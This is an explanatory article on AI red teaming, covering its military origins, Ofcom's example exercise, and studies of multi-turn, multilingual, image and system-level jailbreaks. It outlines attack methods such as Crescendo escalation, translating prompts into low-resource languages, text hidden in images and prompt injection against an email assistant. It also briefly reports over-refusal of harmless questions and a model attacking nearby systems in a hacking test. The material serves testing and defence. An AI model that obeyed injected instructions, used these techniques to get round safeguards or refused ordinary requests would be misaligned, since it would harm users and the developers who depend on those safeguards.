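# The limits of AI red teaming and how to address them

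## What AI red teaming is and how an exercise runs

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail, so that its developers can study and fix the failures. The system under test, or target, may be a language model on its own or a product built around one, such as a shopping chatbot. Failures include hate speech, false medical advice, leaked personal data and help with weapons. By 2024 every major model developer claimed to do some form of this testing, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator.

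Governments also took up AI red teaming. A US executive order of October 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and told developers of the most powerful models to share their results. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition leaves out most of what a tester would need to know: which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, and what should happen when they find a flaw. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but those questions remain.

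### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from military games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. The idea is older than the name. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likens the military red team to the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

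In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending teams to mount mock attacks on classified computer systems, and the practice spread through the security industry. AI red teaming grew out of this practice and out of the work of independent hackers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) recounts how companies that had once threatened hackers with legal action were paying them to report flaws by the early 2010s. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies could borrow an established practice of inviting attacks to find flaws. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then.

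Not all of security red teaming's practices carried over to AI. Security teams routinely study realistic attackers and use coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares these mature habits with the much younger practice of AI red teaming. Security testers also have a fairly clear measure of success, since they either get into the network or they don't. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that "breaking" a language model usually means getting it to produce something unwanted, and somebody has to decide what is unwanted. There may also be no attacker. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", who mean no harm but may come to harm anyway.

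### One exercise from start to finish

Ofcom uses a fictional case to show the usual order of events in an exercise. A large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. Its managers worry that the chatbot will produce content that promotes eating disorders.

The service begins by assembling its testers, drawn from its own staff and joined by an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders. The team then sets the scope. It decides to cover anorexia, bulimia and binge eating, and collects examples of content on either side of the line. These become the success criteria, the written rules for which behaviour of the target counts as a failure. (The name can confuse: a success for the attacker is a failure of the target.)

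The team next sets out a threat model, which states who might attack or misuse the target, what they can control and what harm they could cause. Here the team imagines two children. One comes across harmful content while asking about exercise, food or celebrities, and the other already has an eating disorder and uses code words to look for such content. For an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, for example by browsing or sending messages, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends establishing whether the attacker can only type messages as a user or can also tamper with what the tools return and what the agent stores in memory. Such tampering makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page to divert the agent from its user's task.

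To automate the attacks, a service would at this point choose a model to write them, give it a list of goals and cap the number of attempts. Whether or not the attacks are automated, someone has to write instructions covering what to look for, which methods are allowed and what is off limits.

The team then writes its first attack prompts by hand, using known techniques such as role play, in which the tester asks the model to answer as a fictional character. A language model turns these prompts into 10,000 variations. Testing can be single-turn, with one prompt and one reply, or multi-turn, with a whole conversation in which the tester can adjust to the target's replies. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its rules forbid.

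A judge, which can be a person or a program, goes through the ten thousand replies and decides whether each attack met the success criteria. The fictional team uses software that classifies text and images, then calculates an attack success rate, which here is the share of prompts that drew out eating-disorder content. The team learns that the chatbot does worse with images than with text and is weakest against role play. Labeling each reply only "safe" or "unsafe" can hide whether the model refused a dangerous request or merely failed to understand it. The safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates the two, because a more capable successor might understand the request and comply.

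A finding is a confirmed failure, recorded so that others can reproduce it. In Ofcom's example, the service adds filters on what users can ask and what the chatbot can show, sends its report to the model's developer and to eating-disorder groups, and delays the launch until the filters work. In practice, experts told Ofcom, some companies skip the repairs in their hurry to launch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a step to those in Ofcom's example, turning every successful attack into an automatic test that each new version must pass before release.

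Ofcom estimates that such an exercise takes 143 person-days of labour, excluding computing and the cost of the fixes. Only 55 of those days go on the attack. The rest go on planning, analysis and writing up, when the team makes many of the decisions that shape the result.

### Who or what does the attacking

*Reality Check*, a position paper on AI evaluation (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes several kinds of red teaming by who takes part. Expert red teaming uses people who know how to attack systems or who know the subject being tested, such as medicine or fraud. OpenAI invited about 50 such experts to test GPT-4 before its release, for 10 to 40 hours each. Public red teaming uses people with no training in attacking systems, in the hope that they will find failures experts would not think to look for, such as those in a dialect that no expert speaks. Public testers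 usually have less time. In the public and crowdworker exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task.

In automated red teaming, programs generate the attacks, so a team can run many of them quickly. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) gave its own system 68 goals in ordinary language, and the system ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials, in about three hours. Hybrid testing combines people and programs. Ofcom's fictional team, for example, wrote prompts by hand and used a model to generate more from them. Schwartz and colleagues also use "hybrid" for exercises that mix experts with the public. The usual argument for combining people and programs, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) repeats, is that programs provide breadth and people provide depth.

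Most published red-teaming work is automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 manual exercises. Companies publish only part of what they do, so the count probably understates how much testing people still do by hand. The paper also showed that the wording of red-teaming instructions changes results.

### Benchmarks and field tests

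Red teaming is one of several ways to examine an AI system. Another is a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers. One safety benchmark that Ofcom describes, from the industry group ML Commons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the questions are fixed, anyone can rank models by score, but the benchmark becomes less useful over time. Its questions can leak into the data that developers train on, and it doesn't cover new forms of misuse. Red teamers can investigate any weakness they find, but each exercise is then different, so a company that has red teamed two models may still be unable to tell which is safer.

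In a field test, ordinary people use a system for ordinary purposes instead of attacking it. Researchers watch them, ideally over several sessions, and record what happens to them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried all three approaches on the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. For the benchmark-like part of one task, meal planning, NIST used eight set prompts, including requests for a Fourth of July barbecue on a $50 budget and for one that allowed for a nut allergy. It told the red teamers to get the application to recommend forbidden ingredients or withhold food information the user had asked for. It told the field testers to plan a meal around their own diets. Afterwards, NIST asked the red teamers how many of their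 attacks had worked and the field testers how likely they were to cook the meal.

Fixed prompts and red teaming gave different results. NIST (2025) scored the applications from 0 to 10 for risks to validity and reliability, with 10 the worst. In the scores based on trained annotators' labels of the conversations, one travel planner received 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 under red teaming, while one meal planner received 6.30 and 3.74. The fixed-prompt scores are based on only five prompts for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, so this is weak evidence about which method is stricter. The scores do show that an application can look sound under one kind of test and poor under another.

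### Six known limitations

Schwartz and colleagues favour red teaming as a complement to benchmarks, and they list six limitations with a remedy for each.

| Limitation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Include multi-turn conversations, several languages and dialects, and tasks that mix text with images or sound |
| Tester biases | Recruit beyond the usual settings, broaden the data, ask testers what they regard as harmful and have them state their own standpoint |
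| Automation | Agree on criteria for generating varied, high-quality test cases by program while keeping human testers' grasp of nuance |
| Resource constraints | Balance costly manual work with cheaper but limited automation, so that smaller organisations can take part |
| Transparency and information sharing | Set guidelines for publishing findings openly while allowing for ethical concerns and possible misuse |
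| Evaluating effectiveness | Build on metrics from information security to define good and bad behaviour and track progress |

This overview is useful but very brief. Schwartz and colleagues give each remedy one sentence and test none of them. Some remedies restate the difficulty. For example, the advice to "balance" manual and automated work is sound, but it doesn't tell a small company how much of each to buy. For the last remedy, they suggest security metrics that include the time it takes to detect an incident and to recover from one. These measure how well defenders look after a running system, and it isn't obvious how they would show whether a red team had looked in the right places. Evidence on whether any of the six remedies works, and at what cost, has to come from other studies.

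### The charge of "security theater"

Red teaming may not yet be a definite method. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six exercises for which they could find public reports, on systems including GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They found no agreement on scope, structure or how to assess the outcome, and called the practice "ill-structured". Some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises, and no developer withheld a model because of the findings.

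Their best-known phrase, "security theater", means measures that reassure people without protecting them. They applied it to the habit of presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk, not to red teaming itself, and they acknowledged that companies may do effective work privately. The complaint has some force because, as CSET observes, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none. Saying "we red-teamed it" therefore guarantees nothing about the product. Standards bodies have started to address the lack of structure. In April 2025, ISO/IEC was developing *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a specification meant to cover terms, planning and methods.

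Yet the same survey also gives a strong reason to keep red teaming. In all six exercises, testers exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and all of the models had already been through other evaluations. The survey probably overstates slightly how often red teaming succeeds, since companies have little reason to publicise exercises that find nothing, but the failures it reports were real.

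## Testing beyond single English text prompts

Schwartz and colleagues list scope first among six limitations. In the simplest red-teaming exercise, a tester sends a model one English text prompt and reads one reply. But people also hold long conversations with chatbots, write in languages such as Yoruba or Japanese, upload photographs and speak aloud. A model that refuses a dangerous request in the simplest test may agree to it in any of these settings, so a team has to decide how many of them to try.

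### Why a conversation can succeed where one prompt fails

A single prompt has to contain the whole harmful request, which gives the model and any filter in front of it a fair chance to recognise the danger. In a conversation, the attacker can spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. A safety filter that checks each message separately may then find nothing to block, as Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. *MT-JailBench* (2026) links this weakness to the abilities that make chatbots useful: accumulating context, inferring what the user wants and acting on it.

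*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined the numbers that models compute internally while replying to Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden topic in small steps. As the conversation went on, the model's internal state while giving a harmful answer came to look more like its state when handling harmless text. Crescendo also got past a defence built on single-prompt examples. These results suggest why safety training on single prompts carries over poorly to conversations, though they don't prove that the model answers *because* it represents the answer as harmless.

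Conversation can work against the attacker too, because an early refusal stays on the page for the model to read. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, found that models refused the opening message in 29% of their test conversations. Only 6.6% of those conversations went on to produce anything unsafe, against 54.7% of all conversations. (Some of that gap must come from the requests themselves, since the most blatant ones draw the first refusals.)

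Researchers still disagree about why multi-turn attacks work. *SoK* (2026) distinguishes an explanation based on the amount of preceding text from one based on the order of the requests. To tell them apart, a tester has to keep the length constant, for example by comparing an attacker who keeps rephrasing a refused request with one who builds up to it over the same number of messages. If length were enough, a program could pad its attacks with almost any text, but if order matters, somebody has to plan the conversation.

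### How much the conversation itself adds

The best-known evidence comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers tried to elicit responses to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. They attacked versions of a small Llama model, each with a different defence. Up to three people tried each request, and reviewers and a program checked the apparent successes. Li and colleagues compared these results with six automated attacks that each sent a single prompt, counting a request as a success if any of the six worked. Against three defences, the red teamers succeeded on more requests than the automated attacks did, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against a fourth, closed defence, the red teamers had a 70.4% success rate. Its developers had reported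 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they come from different set-ups.

This result seriously weakened the case for single-prompt testing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Besides having several messages where the programs had one, the human attackers were skilled professionals who could change their approach when something failed. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one message, but Li and colleagues never limited anyone to a single message, so nobody knows how the same people would have done with just one. They may have done well. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed the same conversations into single prompts, and the best of three versions often did as well as the original or better.

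Gibbs and colleagues removed human skill from the comparison between single prompts and conversations. They wrote each attack once, in disguised wording, then sent it both as one prompt and as a series of shorter ones. They hand-labelled 382 cases across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Single prompts succeeded in 21.0% of attempts and conversations in 24.1%, a very small difference.

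The average hides large differences between models, however. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the time only the single prompt worked. Weaker models often failed to follow the disguised request in either form. Among attacks that the model understood, the gap widened to 28.7% against 36.1%. The figures for any one model are rough, since the experiment covered 382 cases across eight models. The messages were also fixed in advance, so the experiment measures the effect of splitting up a request but not the effect of the attacker reacting to the model's replies.

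*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) describes an attack program that reads each refusal and rewrites its next message accordingly. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the program achieved 35% of its attack goals with one message and 86% with up to five.

A five-message conversation also gives the attacker five tries, though. If each try had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, even if the conversation itself didn't help. Real tries aren't independent, because some goals are hard every time, so five separate prompts would probably fall short of 88%. But a fair test would still compare the conversation with five separate prompts, because comparing it with one overstates how much the conversation helps. *MT-JailBench* found the same problem more widely. Some multi-turn methods lost much of their advantage once the test limited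 how much the attacker could search.

Results from 2026 support the narrower claim that conversations expose particular weaknesses in particular models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on an AI agent that handles payments, once as single prompts and once as conversations. At the middle difficulty levels, attacks using forged receipts caused a forbidden transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-prompt attempts and 112 of 2,183 conversations. False claims of authority worked in 5 of 18,885 single-prompt attempts and 13 of 17,666 conversations, and plain requests for a transfer worked in 1 of 13,188 and 3 of 12,730. A developer who saw only the average across attack types might conclude that conversations are dangerous in general and miss that the agent's handling of receipts needs fixing.

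Averages can likewise hide where a model is weak. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other language models over several turns, with 315 trials against each target. The attackers succeeded in 7.9% of trials against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in a larger follow-up where the model had to keep a secret from earlier in the session, Opus failed in 38 of 60 trials and Gemini in 12. When the attacker appealed to an invented authority, Gemini failed in 47 of 60 trials and Opus in none. A company choosing between the two would want to know which of these situations will arise in its product.

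The overall level of risk is harder to estimate. *AMT-X* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks on six models succeeded 97.6 to 100% of the time by a lenient standard, but the rate was 19 to 33 percentage points lower when the reply had to be complete and usable. Each run used only 42 attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest automated attack succeeded on 5.0 to 8.8% of goals against three Anthropic models, counting only successes that at least four of five judge models confirmed. The two studies used different attacks, targets and rules for success, and neither isolated the effect of using multiple turns.

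### Languages other than English

In 2023, attackers could often jailbreak a model just by translating a harmful prompt. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies, including an early one in which prompts in languages with little training text jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely written languages.

Translating a single harmful prompt into a low-resource language is now much less likely to produce a harmful reply. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent seven commercial models 47 harmful prompts, machine-translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model to give harmful replies to more than a tenth of them in any language, with a peak of 17.4% in isiZulu. They then replayed 55 of the conversations that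 Li and colleagues had collected, also in translation. In Kiswahili, between 41.8% and 70.9% of these produced harmful replies, depending on the model. A team that tests other languages only with single prompts could easily conclude that models are now safe in those languages.

Singhania and colleagues measured the two factors together, on six models and in seven languages. Their program wrote each message in English, translated it for the target, and translated the reply back before writing the next one. For the four larger models, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply was as follows:

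| | First turn | By the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

Extending English conversations to five turns raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points, and switching from English to Japanese raised it by 13 points at the first turn. If these effects had only added up, 49% of five-turn Japanese conversations would have failed, but 62% did. A team that tested only long English conversations and single Japanese prompts would therefore have underestimated the risk of long Japanese conversations. The measure exaggerates the role of length a little, because it counts a conversation as failed once any reply is unsafe, so the rate can only rise from turn to turn. The absolute rates also depend heavily on which program judges the replies. A second judge, which missed many real violations, gave rates four to five times lower.

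### When a low rate means the model didn't understand

A low failure rate in another language can be reassuring or uninformative. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (October 2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They assembled 400 English prompts, 172 adapted from existing collections and 228 newly written about Nigerian politics, ethnic relations and daily life, and translated them all into the other two languages. Native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 replies, 120 for each model in each language. The attack success rates below are the shares of prompts that drew a harmful reply.

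| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

Four of the six models had lower attack success rates in Yoruba than in English, partly because some of them didn't understand the prompts. Qwen3's attack success rate was near zero, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused only 1%, and most of its replies were unrelated to the question. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the prompt. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, these two models understood far more of the prompts than in Yoruba and produced harmful replies more often than in English.

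GPT-4o mini failed in the more familiar way, refusing 47% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its harmful replies more than doubled. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages, and its rate of harmful replies stayed at 13% or below in each, so a model can understand a language and still refuse harmful requests in it.

According to the comprehension scores, GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe and suggests that annotators may not have treated refusals consistently. With 120 replies per cell, differences of a few points also mean little. All six models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and every prompt was single-turn, so the study is more useful for learning how to read multilingual results than for judging how today's best models behave. Its advice to report comprehension next to every refusal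 or harm rate takes little effort to follow.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Translated prompts can miss local harms because translation usually keeps a prompt's subject. In one case that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, a model recommended toxic local products as safe in Hausa. No tester would find this by translating an American list of dangerous questions. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, add that an expression may be harmless in one community and offensive in another. They recommend treating translation as a choice that affects the result rather than as a neutral first step.

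The largest comparison is *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026). The researchers removed the harmful terms from 200 HarmBench requests and translated the rest into as many as 60 languages. They then filled the gaps with either general terms or local ones, such as the names of regional groups, institutions and historical events. They tested open models, which anyone can download.

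English results were a poor guide to how models handled translated prompts. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B did worst in English, with 13.0% unsafe answers, but fell to 5.3% in translation. Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% throughout.

Local details lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on these requests, but they exposed different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the surrounding wording the same, general and local versions succeeded about equally often. Of the requests that worked in at least one version, only 40 to 45% worked in both. A team that used only translated prompts would have missed many of the others.

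Language models supplied the local details and judged the replies. In a small check covering 11 languages, people rated the prompts' cultural fit at an encouraging 4.46 out of 5. But the experiment put local names into questions that were first written in English, so it can't show what people in those places would have thought to ask.

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge on stereotypes in English and regional languages. More than 350 participants from nine countries tested four models, according to *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from Singapore's AI safety institute. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only a single prompt.

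The 70% in that headline is a share of the incidents found, not a failure rate. If participants also wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the models would have been equally biased in those languages and in English. The 86.1% figure qualifies the research on conversations, since it suggests that ordinary prejudice can appear without five turns of careful persuasion.

In a second challenge in 2026, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

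### Images and speech

The studies by Singhania, Anyanwu, Neuwinger and their colleagues all used text. Many products now also accept pictures and sound, and there are good reasons to expect new failures with these inputs. A filter that checks typed words may miss words in a photograph. A harmless picture and a harmless caption can mean something harmful together. Speech adds accents, background noise and tone of voice, which written prompts lack.

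Derner and Batistič found in 2025 that models' weaknesses in languages with little training text get worse when a prompt combines text with an image. In a 2026 study by Rastogi and colleagues, people in Nigeria and Ghana red teamed image generators and found harms that Western safety frameworks were not designed to detect. Anyanwu and colleagues' summaries of these studies give no rates, so they support including images in tests but don't show how much extra risk to expect.

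Developers therefore have no sound way to estimate a product's failure rate with images or speech from its rate with text. Some harms have no text equivalent. For example, a chatbot can describe an extremely thin body without breaking any rules and then break them by drawing one, so Ofcom's fictional team had to classify images separately.

### What full coverage would cost

Suppose a team wants to test 20 kinds of harm in 10 languages, in text, images and speech, with both single prompts and conversations. That makes 20 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 combinations. At 30 attempts per combination and five minutes per attempt, the attacking alone would take 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour person-days. That is nearly seven times the 55 person-days that Ofcom allowed for its example.

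Even that effort would leave gaps. If a combination fails one time in ten, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails one time in a hundred, the chance drops to 26%. A chatbot with millions of users would produce the rarer failure every day. The estimate also leaves out the choice of attack technique, although *APort Vault* found that the effect of conversation depended almost entirely on the technique. Trying five techniques in each combination would raise the total to 15,000 hours.

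Software testers have long reduced such grids by covering every pair of values instead of every combination: each harm in each language, each language in each medium, each harm at each conversation length, and so on. This requires at least 200 combinations here, because 20 harms and 10 languages form 200 pairs and each combination can contain only one of them. Two hundred are also enough if the team plans them carefully, testing each harm once in each language and rotating the three media and two lengths through those ten combinations. This reduces the work from 3,000 hours to 500.

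The smaller plan saves tests by covering fewer of the failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm only in Hindi and only in speech. The smaller plan tests self-harm in Hindi once, in one of the three media, so it has a one-in-three chance of trying speech. If the failure also requires a long conversation, the chance is one in six. Testing pairs would probably be enough if language, medium, length and topic acted more or less separately. Singhania and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that, since language and length reinforced each other and the success rate also varied with the topic.

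### Three ways to choose

No team can test everything, so most of the proposed remedies concern how to use limited testing time. The most common advice is to use native speakers; the section on testers covers how to recruit them. Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the machine-translated opening of a conversation, then continue it in their own way for up to ten messages. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a harmful reply.

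| Language | Machine-translated script | Native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |

Overall the rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. That was a larger rise than in isiXhosa or isiZulu, so much of the improvement must come from having a person who reacts to the replies instead of following a script. The samples were also small. Kiswahili had one speaker, and the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so the result of hiring a single native speaker depends heavily on the person.

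Native speakers seem hard to replace when it comes to reading the answers. Without them, Anyanwu and colleagues could not have told a safe Yoruba reply from a confused one. Software may be good enough for writing the first round of prompts. Singhania and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same opening prompts in four languages, and the success rates differed by no more than five points, even in Bengali, which had the least training text. A sensible division of labour would have programs send translated prompts widely and native speakers check the replies, then take over wherever something looks odd. This reserves native speakers, who are scarce, for the work only they can do, but it will miss harms that nobody thought to put in the original list.

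Local prompts address that gap, and Neuwinger and colleagues' results suggest adding them to translated prompts rather than replacing them. Machine-made local prompts cost little. From 200 English requests, the pipeline produced a benchmark of more than 216,000 prompts, 9,463 of them with local details. Prompts written by local people cost far more and are probably better at finding subjects outsiders don't know about, though neither study compared the two kinds directly.

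A team should also include harmless local questions, because a model that refuses many legitimate questions fails the people asking them. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench prompts, but it also refused 31.8% of harmless questions phrased in the same way. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, as human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

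The last remedy is to sample by use and severity, which means testing most heavily the settings that people use most and the harms that would be worst. None of the studies above tested this, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and judgment. The 500 hours that the pairwise plan needs are enough for 6,000 attempts. The team could first make 10 attempts at each of the 200 combinations, which would catch a one-in-ten failure about 65% of the time. It could then make 100 more attempts at each of the 40 combinations that looked weakest in the first round, that many customers use, or that involve the gravest harms. In those 40, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure would rise to 63%, from 26% if the attempts were spread evenly. The other 160 would get 10 attempts each instead of 30.

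Ranking languages by number of users makes sense when testing for harms to ordinary people, such as bad medical advice, because a failure in a widely spoken language will reach more of them. But someone who wants help with a weapon will choose whichever language works, even one that few customers speak, such as isiZulu. For the most dangerous requests, a team that uses this ranking will tend to skip the languages a determined attacker would try first.

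## Testing deployed systems instead of models alone

Besides languages, media and conversation lengths, a red team has to choose what system to test. Most of the studies so far sent prompts to a model and read its replies, but customers use products, which add software, data and access around the model. Each addition can create failures that the model doesn't have on its own.

### Why the model can pass and the product fail

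A model without access to a company's customer records can't leak them, but it can once a developer connects it to the company's files. The developer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and a careless one can make the model less cautious. Retrieved documents bring in text written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection. Tools let the model take harmful actions as well as give bad replies, and its permissions determine how much damage those actions can do. If the product has a memory, a planted instruction may take effect days later. Other agents can pass on bad instructions, and users may act on a wrong answer because the assistant looks official.

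How a system is used matters as much as its components. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, points out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that mistakes in the summaries are far more dangerous.

A deployed system can also be safer than the model alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it during a hacking exercise. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and supporting software. Testing only the model can therefore overstate a product's risk as well as understate it.

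### The case for a wider scope

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in finished models and neglects the social and technical system around them. Red teaming began as a way to question plans before carrying them out, and they want to restore that purpose. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which examines the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the data stage, it would ask who could tamper with the training data, and at retirement, what happens to stored records and to people who relied on the old system. In Ofcom's fictional exercise, a macro-level team would have asked, before anyone wrote an attack prompt, whether a service used mostly by children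 needed a chatbot that generates images.

Majumdar and colleagues propose this approach but don't test it. They concede that it would be hard to coordinate and that practices from cybersecurity may not suit systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. The proposal also risks stretching the term "red teaming" too far. A red team responsible for everything from the business case to the deletion of old logs would do much of the work of product managers, lawyers and auditors, and might have little time to attack the system.

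Their narrower claim, that model tests miss flaws elsewhere in the system, has better support. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, and the first is to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. The team identifies a plausible harm, then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. This also avoids wasted effort, such as testing a small model with requests disguised in an encoding it may not understand.

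The second lesson is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple tricks aimed at several parts of a system often work as well or better. The remaining lessons are that red teaming differs from benchmarking, automation widens coverage, human judgment remains essential, harms such as bias are common but hard to measure, language models worsen old security risks and add new ones, and the work never ends.

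Microsoft's cases show how different the failures can be:

- **A flaw in the model.** A model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities. It often complied when the team placed the instructions on a picture.
- **A flaw in the surrounding software.** An AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A specially made video file could exploit it to reach the service's internal resources. The service's developers updated the program and cut it off from the network.
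- **A failure without an attacker.** The team asked an image generator for scenes with, say, a secretary and a boss, without giving their genders. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes.

No conversation with the video service's model would have revealed the FFmpeg flaw. Another operation combined both types of weakness to reach internal functions and private data that the model did not have on its own. The testers used prompt injections to discover the functions' names, planted a further instruction that made the model write a script to run them, and used the script to extract the data.

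These cases come from one company, which chose which ones to publish. They show that serious flaws exist outside the model, but not what share of flaws a model-only test would miss.

### Narrowing the scope of an email assistant

A threat model makes a system-level test manageable. According to CSET, it determines which tests are in scope and how to judge the results. In one of CSET's examples, a company assistant can read, write and send email and has access to private data. An attacker who knows something about the assistant uses prompt injection to try to make it send that data out. A team could turn this example into a brief like the one below.

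| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | An outsider who knows roughly how the assistant works |
| What can the attacker control? | The contents of emails sent to an employee, including text the employee can't see, but not the system prompt or anyone's account |
| Which asset is at risk? | The customer records, finances and plans that the assistant can open |
| What counts as a failure? | Private data reaches an outside address without an employee's approval |
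| What does the exercise leave out? | Dishonest employees, stolen passwords, inaccurate summaries and damage the assistant causes without an attacker |

The brief settles cases that people would otherwise dispute. The assistant can give the finance director the quarterly figures on request, but emailing them to a stranger is a failure. If the assistant obeys a hidden instruction and a filter then blocks the outgoing message, the attack counts as unsuccessful under the written rule. The team should still record what happened, since only the filter prevented the leak and somebody may later change it.

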